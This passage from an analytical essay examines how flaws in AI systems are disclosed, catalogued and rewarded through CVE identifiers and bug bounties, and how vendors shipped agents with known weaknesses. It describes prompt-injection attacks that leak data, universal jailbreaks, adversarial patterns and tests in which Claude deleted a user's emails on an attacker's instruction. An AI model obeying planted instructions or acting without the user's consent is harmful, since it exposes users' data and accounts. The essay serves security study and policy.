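OpenAI decides where to place limits using source-sink analysis, a method from software security. A source is anything an attacker can use to influence the system, such as a web page. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending a message. Developers look for paths from sources to sinks and put a control on each path. ChatGPT's check on outgoing information, described earlier, is one such control. Programs that the agent builds for the user run in an isolated environment, which prompts the user for consent if they try to communicate unexpectedly.

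David C and OpenAI both expect some attacks to fool the model, distrust filters as the main defence, and want ordinary software to limit the consequences. They differ on which limits to try first. David C would take privileges away from a model that reads a stranger's text, which prevents some useful tasks. OpenAI prefers to let the agent keep its abilities and to block dangerous steps or ask the user about them. This keeps the product useful, but any unguarded path could leak data, and a user who has approved 50 harmless links may not look closely at the next one.

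David C and OpenAI also disagree about the future. David C thinks confusability is inherent in the technology. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, though it adds that using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra gives OpenAI's view some support. It is also consistent with David C's claim, which is only that the risk will never reach zero, but it affects how much usefulness a developer should give up to guard against the remaining risk.

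Attackers can reuse a successful trick more easily against AI agents than against human staff. A con artist who fools one employee has to start again with the next, who has different habits and may have heard a warning. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker can practise on their own account for as long as they like, then send the version that works to thousands of companies at once. A limit adequate for one gullible employee may therefore be too generous for an AI agent, and a company should set limits for all its agents together as well as for each one.

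## How model flaws are reported and rewarded, from 2019

An attack that works on every copy of a model can do less harm if someone with good intentions finds it first and has somewhere to report it. Computer security has a routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they publish the flaw once customers can protect themselves. Many companies encourage reports with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws covered by its published rules.

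### A product, a version and a fix

The routine depends on CVE identifiers, the public numbers that let everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanning program that detects version 2.2.31 of Apache, a common piece of server software, on an organisation's web server. The program looks up that version, finds CVE-2017-9788, and prompts the organisation to install a newer version. By August 2020 the CVE catalogue had about 140,000 entries, and about 120 organisations could assign new identifiers.

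Identifiers also influence which flaws people feel obliged to fix. When US government rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. Commercial security teams also work through lists of identifiers, so a flaw without one can easily end up with no one responsible for fixing it.

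This system assumes that a flaw belongs to one maker's product, affects particular versions, and can be removed in a new release. An altered photograph that fools an image classifier fits these assumptions badly. It may fool several companies' classifiers, nobody can point to a faulty line of code, and retraining may make such errors rarer without eliminating them.

### A flaw with no vendor

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published note VU#425163 on neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent. This is the standard training method, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The note has no CVE identifier. CERT/CC warned that anyone who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can make it give a wrong answer of their choosing. In the cases it knew of, finding a suitable input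 took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers.

CERT/CC gave three examples of attacks. An attacker could make speech-recognition software transcribe a recording as any text they chose, or wear specially made glasses to pass as someone else in photographs. In the third example, from 2019, researchers used stickers on a closed road to make a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

CERT/CC's notes normally list the affected vendors and their responses, but this one lists none because CERT/CC considered the problem generic and notified nobody. It also left the severity score fields empty. CERT/CC said it was "currently unaware of a specific practical solution" and advised developers to use adversarial training, test their models against known attacks, and add other protections around them. It warned that altering inputs beforehand or hiding the gradient would not stop an attacker who knew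 about the defence. That was the main lesson of the broken image defences. The note cites the study by Tramèr and colleagues, which was then a month old.

Parts of the CERT/CC note go too far. Its formal definition can be read as allowing an arbitrarily small change to the input. But a network's scores vary gradually with its input, so a small enough change cannot alter an answer the network favours by some margin. Blaming gradient descent is also debatable, since spammers evaded naive Bayes filters, which don't use it, and Ilyas and colleagues had made a network more robust in 2019 by changing only its training images. CERT/CC acknowledged that other learning systems and attacks exist, but chose to limit its note to this case.

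### Whether an algorithm can have a CVE identifier

Later that year Spring and colleagues, who included three of the note's four authors, worked through what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They began by separating four levels at which a vulnerability can occur:

| Level | What is at fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | How someone set up one installation | An administrator lets every user change a computer's system programs |
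| Implementation | The code of a particular program | A memory error in TensorFlow, a library for building machine learning models |
| Protocol | Shared rules for exchanging data | A weakness in the Bluetooth standard |
| Algorithm | A mathematical procedure | Two different files can have the same MD5 fingerprint |

CVE identifiers mostly cover implementations, so the existing system can handle the TensorFlow error like any other. A weakness in an algorithm is harder to handle because every protocol and program that uses the algorithm inherits it. The CVE list already included one such weakness, CVE-2004-2761, in MD5, a method for calculating a short fingerprint of a file. But a standards body had published MD5, and programmers could switch to another fingerprinting method, whereas nobody had a comparable replacement for gradient descent.

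Under the rules in force in 2020, a flaw was a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks since the late 1980s, has no owner. Spring and colleagues thought the closest thing to a vendor was the researchers who had described the method, but admitted this was a poor fit. Under the rules, a flaw should also count if it violated a product's security policy. For a classifier, an acceptable error rate might serve as that policy. For example, if a company accepts a camera system that misses 2% of intruders, an intruder who can make it fail every time has violated the implied policy.

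Another rule determined how many identifiers to assign. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can cause vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to avoid them, so each program that fails to do so receives its own identifier. If a specification has no safe use, one identifier covers every product that follows it. Spring and colleagues knew of no safe way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, the whole problem should receive a single identifier.

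Spring and colleagues then tried to score the flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 by their reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the classifier over a network, automate the attack, and need neither an account nor any action by a user. If the classifier steers a car, the attack could cause a crash. These conditions give the maximum score of 10.0, even if no confidential data leaks. The flaw would get the same score in software that sorts holiday photographs, which makes the score useless for deciding what to repair first. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault. People had already criticised it for handling medical devices and robots badly.

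Several of CERT/CC's own analysts opposed giving the flaw a CVE identifier, arguing that it had no owner and that many models never receive input from an attacker. They also objected that many organisations must repair anything with a CVE identifier by a deadline, but would have nothing to install for this flaw. They preferred to treat it as a general type of weakness and list it in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which already had an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes badly.

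Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. An identifier might at least make system owners realise that they had taken on more risk than they thought, and lead them to limit how they used the model. But companies rarely reveal which algorithms their systems use, and ordinary scanners can't detect this, so it's also possible that nobody would connect the identifier to a real system.

### Identifiers for individual models

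A trained model looks more like a product, since it has a version and some models stay in use for years. A flaw in Apple's Face ID software had already received an identifier, CVE-2019-8760. Apple said it fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models" but gave no details.

Spring and colleagues imagined an identifier, "CVE-tee", for an attack in which other researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt to stop two widely used vision models from detecting the person wearing it. Anyone could download versions of both models, and one had been available since 2016. Knowing the particular model and attack, a system's owner can consider more specific responses than a general warning about gradient descent would allow. A site might require staff to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern of heat is harder to make than a printed shirt.

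Spring and colleagues observed that every trained model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences. If model flaws received vulnerability identifiers, every machine learning product would therefore have at least one open identifier, probably for years. Someone would also have to decide which of a popular model's many copies and adaptations shared a flaw. Researchers might stop sharing their models if doing so led to a public mark against their work. Spring and colleagues estimated that model flaws would add no more than several hundred identifiers a year to the roughly 20,000 assigned in 2019. That estimate seems hard to reconcile with identifiers for every product, unless the organisations assigning them were very selective.

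### Private reports without a repair

Another obstacle was that the two fields disclosed flaws differently. Security researchers usually warn a company before they publish a flaw. Spring and colleagues found that machine learning researchers normally published attacks on models without warning anyone, and were under pressure to publish quickly. If a flaw in a widely used product received an identifier on the day such a paper appeared, the product's maker would have no time to prepare.

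Security and machine learning researchers had become more alike in how they reported flaws by 2023, since both Preamble and Greshake's group had privately reported prompt injection to the companies concerned. Secrecy is useful while a maker prepares a repair, but when no complete repair exists, it mainly keeps other developers from taking precautions, as it did for four months after Preamble's report.

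*Securing AI* (2022), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that disclosure should concentrate on mitigations and reach users as well as vendors, because repairs to models are often expensive, incomplete or harmful to performance. Users would have to make more of the security decisions themselves, as they do when they run a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. CSET also pointed out that a company may adapt a model to each customer, so that an attack that works on one copy fails on another.

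A scanner can find an outdated web server without attacking it, but the owner of an adapted model may have to try an attack to learn whether it works. This makes demonstrations more important for machine learning. CSET thought that publishing working attacks carried limited danger because attacks on machine learning tended to be fragile outside the laboratory. That judgement made sense for altered photographs that had to survive changes in light and camera angle. It was much less convincing once attackers could write an attack in plain English and send it by email, as Greshake and colleagues showed the following year.

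*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022. Participants from industry, government and universities agreed that existing security frameworks could cover AI but would need adjustment, partly because people often cannot agree on what counts as a vulnerability. For example, sunglasses make face recognition less accurate, but few would call wearing them an attack, while wearing glasses with a pattern designed to defeat the same system plainly is one. The classifier fails in both cases, and the difference lies in the wearer's intention and in what the owner promised the system would withstand.

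### Grading attacks by the harm they do

Companies that sold AI products had to decide which reports to accept before anyone had settled these questions. Most of the large ones now judge a report much more by what the attack does to someone besides the attacker than by how it fools the model.

Microsoft has the clearest scheme for grading severity. It grades a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can take another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click. Adversarial examples, such as altered images, receive the same grades for the same harm. An attack that only influences what the model writes is a separate case.

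Microsoft cites Greshake and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli for these two entries, which is direct evidence that the people who wrote the rules knew the research. The citations don't show that the research determined the grades, which follow the older security practice of judging a flaw by its consequences. The grades fit the design framing, because the same weakness in a model can be critical in one product and harmless in another.

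Google set similar rules in October 2023. It accepted reports of prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account, and of altered inputs that reliably defeat a security control. It excluded misclassifications with no convincing route to harm, jailbreaks in a user's own session, and factual mistakes. The two companies differ on smaller points. For example, Google would accept reports of extracting a product's hidden instructions if the instructions contained sensitive information, while Microsoft doesn't consider extracting them a vulnerability.

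Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered many AI reports until 2025, explained why Google treated some problems differently. The rules separated a vulnerability, which "requires a fix", from an abuse risk, which is often part of a useful feature. Google would usually keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse. This is almost the same as the distinction between a fix and a mitigation.

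In October 2025 Google moved its AI bug bounty rules into a dedicated programme, having already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. Press accounts disagree about what the programme covers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injections among the flaws covered. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives as qualifying examples an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email.

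The accounts are compatible if the exclusion applies to direct injection, in which users manipulate a model in their own session. TechRadar's quotation from Google supports this reading, since Google asks people to use each product's feedback button to report "content-based issues, including jailbreaks and alignment issues" and doesn't mention injection in that sentence. Even SecurityWeek lists as in scope attacks that change a victim's account or leak data without approval, which indirect injection is an obvious way to carry out. A researcher who read only the headline exclusion might have withheld a valuable report.

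Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explained why Google prefers people to report content problems through the feedback button. The button records the model version and the context of the conversation, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Reports sent this way become training examples, whereas a bounty programme handles each one as a separate defect. In effect, Google applies the bug framing to account takeovers and the statistical framing to jailbreaks.

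### OpenAI and the 50% rule

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* reported that the program excluded problems with the content of prompts and answers unless they had a further, verifiable security impact. OpenAI excluded them because, it said, safety problems in a model are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report these problems through a separate form so that researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

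OpenAI's programme paid $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and up to $20,000 in exceptional cases. It barred participants from publishing what they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, called the ban "shortsighted" because the public might never hear of a risk that OpenAI had decided not to repair. Her objection is stronger for flaws in models than for ordinary bugs, because a company is more likely to leave model flaws partly unrepaired.

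In March 2026 OpenAI added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommended fixes.

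The restructuring email described at the start worked 50% of the time in testing, so it would only just qualify. An attack that worked 10% of the time would fall short. Yet if attempts are independent, an attacker who sent it 20 times would have about an 88% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The threshold is also hard to test precisely. If an attack really works half the time, a researcher who tries it ten times has about a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of trials.

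Some threshold is reasonable because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A single strange action may never happen again, and engineers can't tell whether a repair worked unless they can reproduce the problem. But a 50% threshold is a better measure of how easily OpenAI can study an attack than of the danger to users.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 50% threshold is far too high because some flaws could do serious damage even if they worked once. The post also quotes the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts attacks that work only some of the time if their impact is high and the researcher can rule out a fluke. The threshold may therefore be less strict in practice than the announcement suggests. At the time of the post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average recent payment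 was $250, the minimum. These figures could mean that OpenAI's products are hard to attack, that few people know of the programme, or that its reviewers are strict. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects.

The rules of the three companies are easiest to compare on two attacks:

| Attack | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
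| Text from an outsider makes an assistant leak its user's private data | Critical if the user need not act, Important if they must | Up to $15,000 before bonuses | Accepted if it works at least half the time |
| A user gets a model to write forbidden text | May investigate, but gives no severity grade | Directs reports to product feedback | Excluded, apart from private programmes for certain harms |

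Microsoft is the most open to reports about content. Its list includes hate speech, false election information and instructions for dangerous weapons. It also considers how detailed an answer is and whether the information is easy to find elsewhere.

### Paying for certain jailbreaks

A company can pay for jailbreaks if it defines success narrowly enough, as OpenAI does in its private programmes. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited selected researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A later contest for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for a similar "universal" jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

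Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks since August 2024, according to the forum post, and its maximum reward has risen from $15,000 to $35,000. It runs these contests partly to test separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Like OpenAI, it accepts only applicants with relevant experience.

A company can count, reproduce and try to block a jailbreak that defeats every question in a fixed test, so it resembles a bug more closely than one rude answer does. But no theory of jailbreaks explains why one about weapons should earn $50,000 when the same company's public bounty excludes one that produces insults, since both exploit a failure of training. The companies pay for weapons jailbreaks because of their possible consequences, and the top reward for one is now more than six times what OpenAI's public safety bounty pays for a hijacked agent.

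### The policies of 264 companies

The largest companies are not typical. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 firms taken from nine lists of AI products compiled by the market research company Gartner. They searched the firms' websites, bug bounty platforms and a directory of security contacts. For 96 firms (36%), they found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

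Only 8% of the companies that build the underlying models had no reporting channel, the lowest share of any group, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues note that outsiders often have less access to such platforms, so the gap may matter less than it seems. But Gartner's lists leave out many small firms that add a chatbot bought from another company to their products, and a preliminary check suggested that these firms rarely have rules about AI.

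The next table shows how often the policies explicitly included or excluded some common types of flaw. The numbers are small but more reliable than the percentages in the paper's text, which gives two different figures for some types.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers or by other means | 9 | 1 |
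| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most readily accepted reports of flaws that they could describe as violations of an ordinary security rule. They also welcomed reports of attempts to copy their models, which are valuable property. They mostly rejected reports that concerned only what a model wrote.

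Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for exclusions. The companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact in eight statements, expected behaviour in seven, problems that nobody could reproduce reliably in five, low risk in four, and flaws that were impossible to patch in two. Google, for example, wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. GitHub accepted a low risk in return for a more usable product.

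Only some of these reasons openly use the statistical framing. Companies that say nobody can fix a flaw accept that some errors will remain, but saying a flaw has no security impact would equally justify excluding an ordinary bug. Companies also have a financial interest in excluding these flaws, because anyone can produce thousands of odd answers from a chatbot and someone has to read every report. The stated reasons therefore show which arguments companies find useful in public, but not how much those arguments influenced the policy.

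Piao and colleagues counted 115 firms whose policies didn't mention AI, though such policies may still cover it. One was Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run programs of their choosing. Only seven firms with a reporting channel refused AI reports altogether. Of the 33 programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most comparable ones, and four paid less.

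The study also measured how long companies took to respond to research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model by using its answers, but Piao and colleagues found no company that clearly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. They date the first rule on prompt injection, from the software company Asana, to 2020. This date is doubtful because the paper gives the month as June in one place and March in another, and Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" only in September 2022. Without Asana's rule, the evidence that companies had become quicker to respond looks weaker, since most of the changes came in 2023 or later.

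Finally, Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 319 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Bounties tend to exclude discrimination and toxic content, which made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation, which made up 15%. But the incidents come mainly from news reports, and journalists can see an offensive answer more easily than a data leak, which a company may quietly repair. The comparison shows that bounties miss much of what the public complains about, but it gives little evidence of whether they miss the most serious attacks.

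### What the EchoLeak identifier covers

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described at the start, shows how the older system can handle a flaw that involves a language model. Its identifier, CVE-2025-32711, refers to a vulnerability in one named product that let an outsider obtain private information. The victim didn't have to click anything, which corresponds to Microsoft's Critical grade. The case followed the usual routine of coordinated disclosure, with a private report, then a repair, then a public record.

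Microsoft closed the route the data left by. The identifier doesn't refer to the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email, even though the attack depended on that tendency. By the reasoning of the 2020 rules, a product should get its own identifier when its maker could have built it safely but didn't. Giving Copilot its own identifier therefore fits the design framing, in which a product can be safe even if its model is fooled. If Microsoft and others had believed that no product could use a language model safely, a single identifier for all such products would have been appropriate by the same reasoning, much like the CERT/CC note.

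This is a workable compromise, but it changes what an identifier does for customers. The owner of the Apache server can look up a version number, install a newer one and scan the server again. Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers, so customers had nothing to install and no version to check. CSET had expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, but the vendor of a hosted assistant can repair a flaw for everyone at once, and users must trust that the repair is complete.

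### One flaw, many companies

Bounties and identifiers tied to a single product don't deal well with attacks that carry over from one model to another. Zou and colleagues used public models to design text that also worked on OpenAI's and Google's models. Someone who finds such text today would have to report it to each company separately, under different rules, and some companies would reject it as a jailbreak. Developers who had built products on the affected models might not be told.

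*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. Legal protection matters because testing a product's defences may breach its terms of use. Piao and colleagues found a promise of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others.

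A shared reporting system could have passed Preamble's report to developers building on GPT-3, but it would also spread working attacks more widely before anyone had a complete defence. Ordinary disclosure limits that danger by keeping a flaw private until a fix is ready. If companies can only mitigate a flaw, the people running the system would have to choose another time to publish, perhaps once the main developers had limited what an attacker could gain.

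## How known flaws affected deployment, from 2018

A company that knows its product has a flaw it can't fully repair can release the product anyway, release it with limits, or hold it back. For classifiers, most of the evidence about these decisions comes from researchers who asked the people building and protecting the classifiers.

### What practitioners told researchers

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, reported on interviews with 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as health care and cybersecurity. At each one, the researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, questioned a developer of machine learning models and someone responsible for security. All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important to their business. Only six were ready to assign staff to protect them from adversarial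 attacks, and only five had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked suitable tools. (The paper's introduction gives a different count, 25 of 28.)

One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and worried far more about deceptive emails and malware. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. The researchers thought the fear of poisoning might come from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write abuse by talking to it on Twitter.

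Many of the analysts assumed that free software libraries such as TensorFlow already resisted these attacks, because the libraries came from large companies. Someone used to the bug framing would expect the same. One engineer, whose view was closer to the statistical framing, didn't expect any system to be immune but wanted to know a system's error rates and the worst that could happen if someone fooled it.

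Of the 15 practitioners at European start-ups whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed, seven doubted that attackers had a motive or the ability, and four considered security someone else's job, such as another team's or the client's. Nine believed that something they already did would protect them, though they often did it for another reason, such as having people check the data to improve quality. A participant from a cybersecurity firm had seen criminals commit "semi-automated fraud" by exploiting gaps in AI systems, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for it. Another, who worked on language software, said that the risk of adversarial behaviour limited how much the product could generate text. This is a rare example in these studies of a known flaw changing a product.

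A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), gives some idea of how often attacks happened. Of the 139 practitioners surveyed, 24 (17.3%) had seen an AI system circumvented, but only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

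Even the five cases are doubtful. Two concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them weren't sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The most detailed account came from a company whose partner employed people to label training data. The labellers feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work, which no defence against altered pixels would have prevented.

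Organisations had more precautions in place if they had experienced or expected a circumvention, or if their respondents knew about adversarial machine learning. Grosse and colleagues say they can't tell whether knowledge leads to concern or concern leads people to learn more. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. Their survey had only 12 participants, and the difference is slim. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none exists, was 0.035 for one measure of security background and 0.056 for the matching measure of machine learning background. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

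Interviews and surveys can record only what people have noticed and are willing to tell. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine learning, so a company that reports none may have missed them. Nine of the people Grosse's group approached declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to them, which probably made the remaining sample look better informed than the industry. But up to 35 respondents may have been academics with no industry experience, which could make attacks look rarer than they are. A company that had abandoned a model because it was too easy to fool would also have had no such model to discuss.

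### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at attacks on working products instead. The group included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton as well as universities. One of their cases is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers:

1. The first layer looks for automation, such as a script that posts the same picture thousands of times.
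2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as an account that acts much faster than a person would.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, for example with a neural network that detects nudity.

Academic attacks usually target the neural network in the last layer. But an attacker who wants to probe that network with thousands of altered pictures must first get past the layer that detects automation. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't know which layer caught it, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post another time. It may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. This approach follows the design framing, although Facebook's engineers were fighting ordinary spammers and didn't need a theory of adversarial examples to arrive at it.

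Another case concerns a commercial detector that examines screenshots of web pages for signs of phishing, in which a fake page imitates a real company's to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and was unsure about 9,174 from the 40 most imitated sites. Apruzzese and colleagues looked through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used cheap tricks:

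| Trick | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping the logo or page | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |

Some pages used more than one trick. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradients, but acknowledged that they couldn't be certain without asking them. The sample also included only pages sent for human review because the detector was unsure about them. A good gradient attack would make the detector confidently wrong, so reviewers would never have seen its pages. The study is therefore much better evidence that simple tricks work than that attackers don't use sophisticated ones.

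Simple tricks can still take skill. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, the winners sent only 320 test pages, compared with 9,982 for the team in fourth place. But the winning attack took two experts until the last day of the six-week contest, while the fourth-placed team had automated most of its work. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of tests, which leaves out this human work.

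Academic research rarely resembled these cases. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks or defences for machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, and 63% used images. Just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real systems. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised machine learning researchers in 2018 for using unrealistic threat models, and the review shows that security researchers often did much the same.

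Companies had economic reasons to pay little attention to adversarial examples. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should give them priority when many attacks that were more common already got past detectors. His position is reasonable for Sophos, but the flaw could still do harm. Attackers choose easy methods because they work, and if companies block those, a gradient attack may become the next easiest. Known attacks could also be few because a successful one gains so little. A spammer who gets one picture past a filter earns almost nothing, so experience with spam filters is weak evidence about the risk to a classifier that approves large payments.

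### When a company needs a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the economic argument into a calculation. It weighs the accuracy that adversarial training usually costs against the attacks it stops. Suppose a company loses the same amount from every mistake, whether or not an attacker caused it. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. The robust model then breaks even when:

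loss of accuracy = ordinary accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model is worth having for the company only if its accuracy is no more than 0.95 percentage points lower, which means at least 94.05%.

The result changes a lot if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes, as they often do. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court can order them to, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same calculation the robust model's accuracy can fall to about 86%.

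Real robust models resist attacks far less well than the calculation assumes. On small colour photographs, Mądry's group reported 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which fell to 45.8% under attack. With attacks again at 1% of inputs, these figures mean that adversarial training is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 17 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The extra computation needed for training raises that threshold. Raff and colleagues put it at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, which looks high, since the method Mądry's group used for those photographs takes roughly eight times the usual amount.

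Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper precautions outside machine learning instead of a robust model. A company can require customers to register with a credit card before they use a classifier, retrain it regularly so that attacks go out of date, or have people check a random sample of its decisions. A digital signature on each training example and its label would reveal later tampering.

Raff and colleagues give the example of a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to check people's identity. Criminals used software to make the faces in stolen photographs appear to move, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. The researchers argue that requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have helped much more than a better face classifier.

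Raff and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the antivirus program Cylance, for which they considered a more robust model one of the few practical remedies. Researchers had extracted text that the program associated with safe software and added some of it to malicious files, which the program then accepted. Spammers had used the same trick with innocent words some 15 years earlier. The maker of an antivirus program can't restrict access to its model, because anyone can buy the program and take it apart at home.

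They advise three kinds of organisation to consider robust models: those that offer attackers a large reward, such as banks; those that supply models to many other companies; and governments and their suppliers. They recommend that other companies plan for robustness in the long run, because better protection elsewhere will eventually make their models the easiest target.

This analysis is weakest in its estimates of how likely each attack is, which come largely from the authors' judgement. The estimated probability of poisoning is close to zero, yet the organisations in Kumar's study feared poisoning most, and it accounted for two of the five attacks on machine learning in Grosse's survey. A company that follows the method should therefore use its own records, and Raff's advice to check a sample of decisions would help it collect them.

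### Releasing assistants that strangers can hijack

Makers of language model products had less reason to doubt that the flaw was real, because by 2023 anyone could read about prompt injection and try it. Each company that connected a model to email or the web was therefore releasing a product with a known weakness.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services. It disclosed in the announcement that testers had found ways plugins could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails if released without safeguards. OpenAI still saw great value in giving the model current information and the ability to act. It first gave access to people from a waiting list, then opened plugins to all paying subscribers in May.

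As one safeguard, OpenAI restricted its own browsing plugin to fetching pages, so that it couldn't submit a form or buy anything. OpenAI said this would reduce some risks but not eliminate them. The plugin could still leak private data by including it in the address of a page it requested. The restriction also didn't cover other companies' plugins. That May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page read through one plugin could make ChatGPT use another plugin to retrieve the user's email.

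Anthropic was more cautious with Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model click and type in a user's browser. In August 2025 it offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers to its most expensive plan. Anthropic considered browser agents inevitable and argued that laboratory tests couldn't reproduce everything people encounter on the web. It published test results showing that, across 123 cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test, Claude read an email with instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons, and deleted them without asking the user.

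Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude was supposed to ask before a purchase or another risky action. Anthropic blocked some types of site, including financial services. Willison still called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. Anthropic wrote that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release.

In October 2025 OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, free to everyone with a recent Mac. Paying customers could use its agent, which can act on web pages, from the first day. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of security, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post about the launch. Stuckey compared it to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people learned to live with through better software and more careful habits.

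| Product | First users | Published success rate at launch | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
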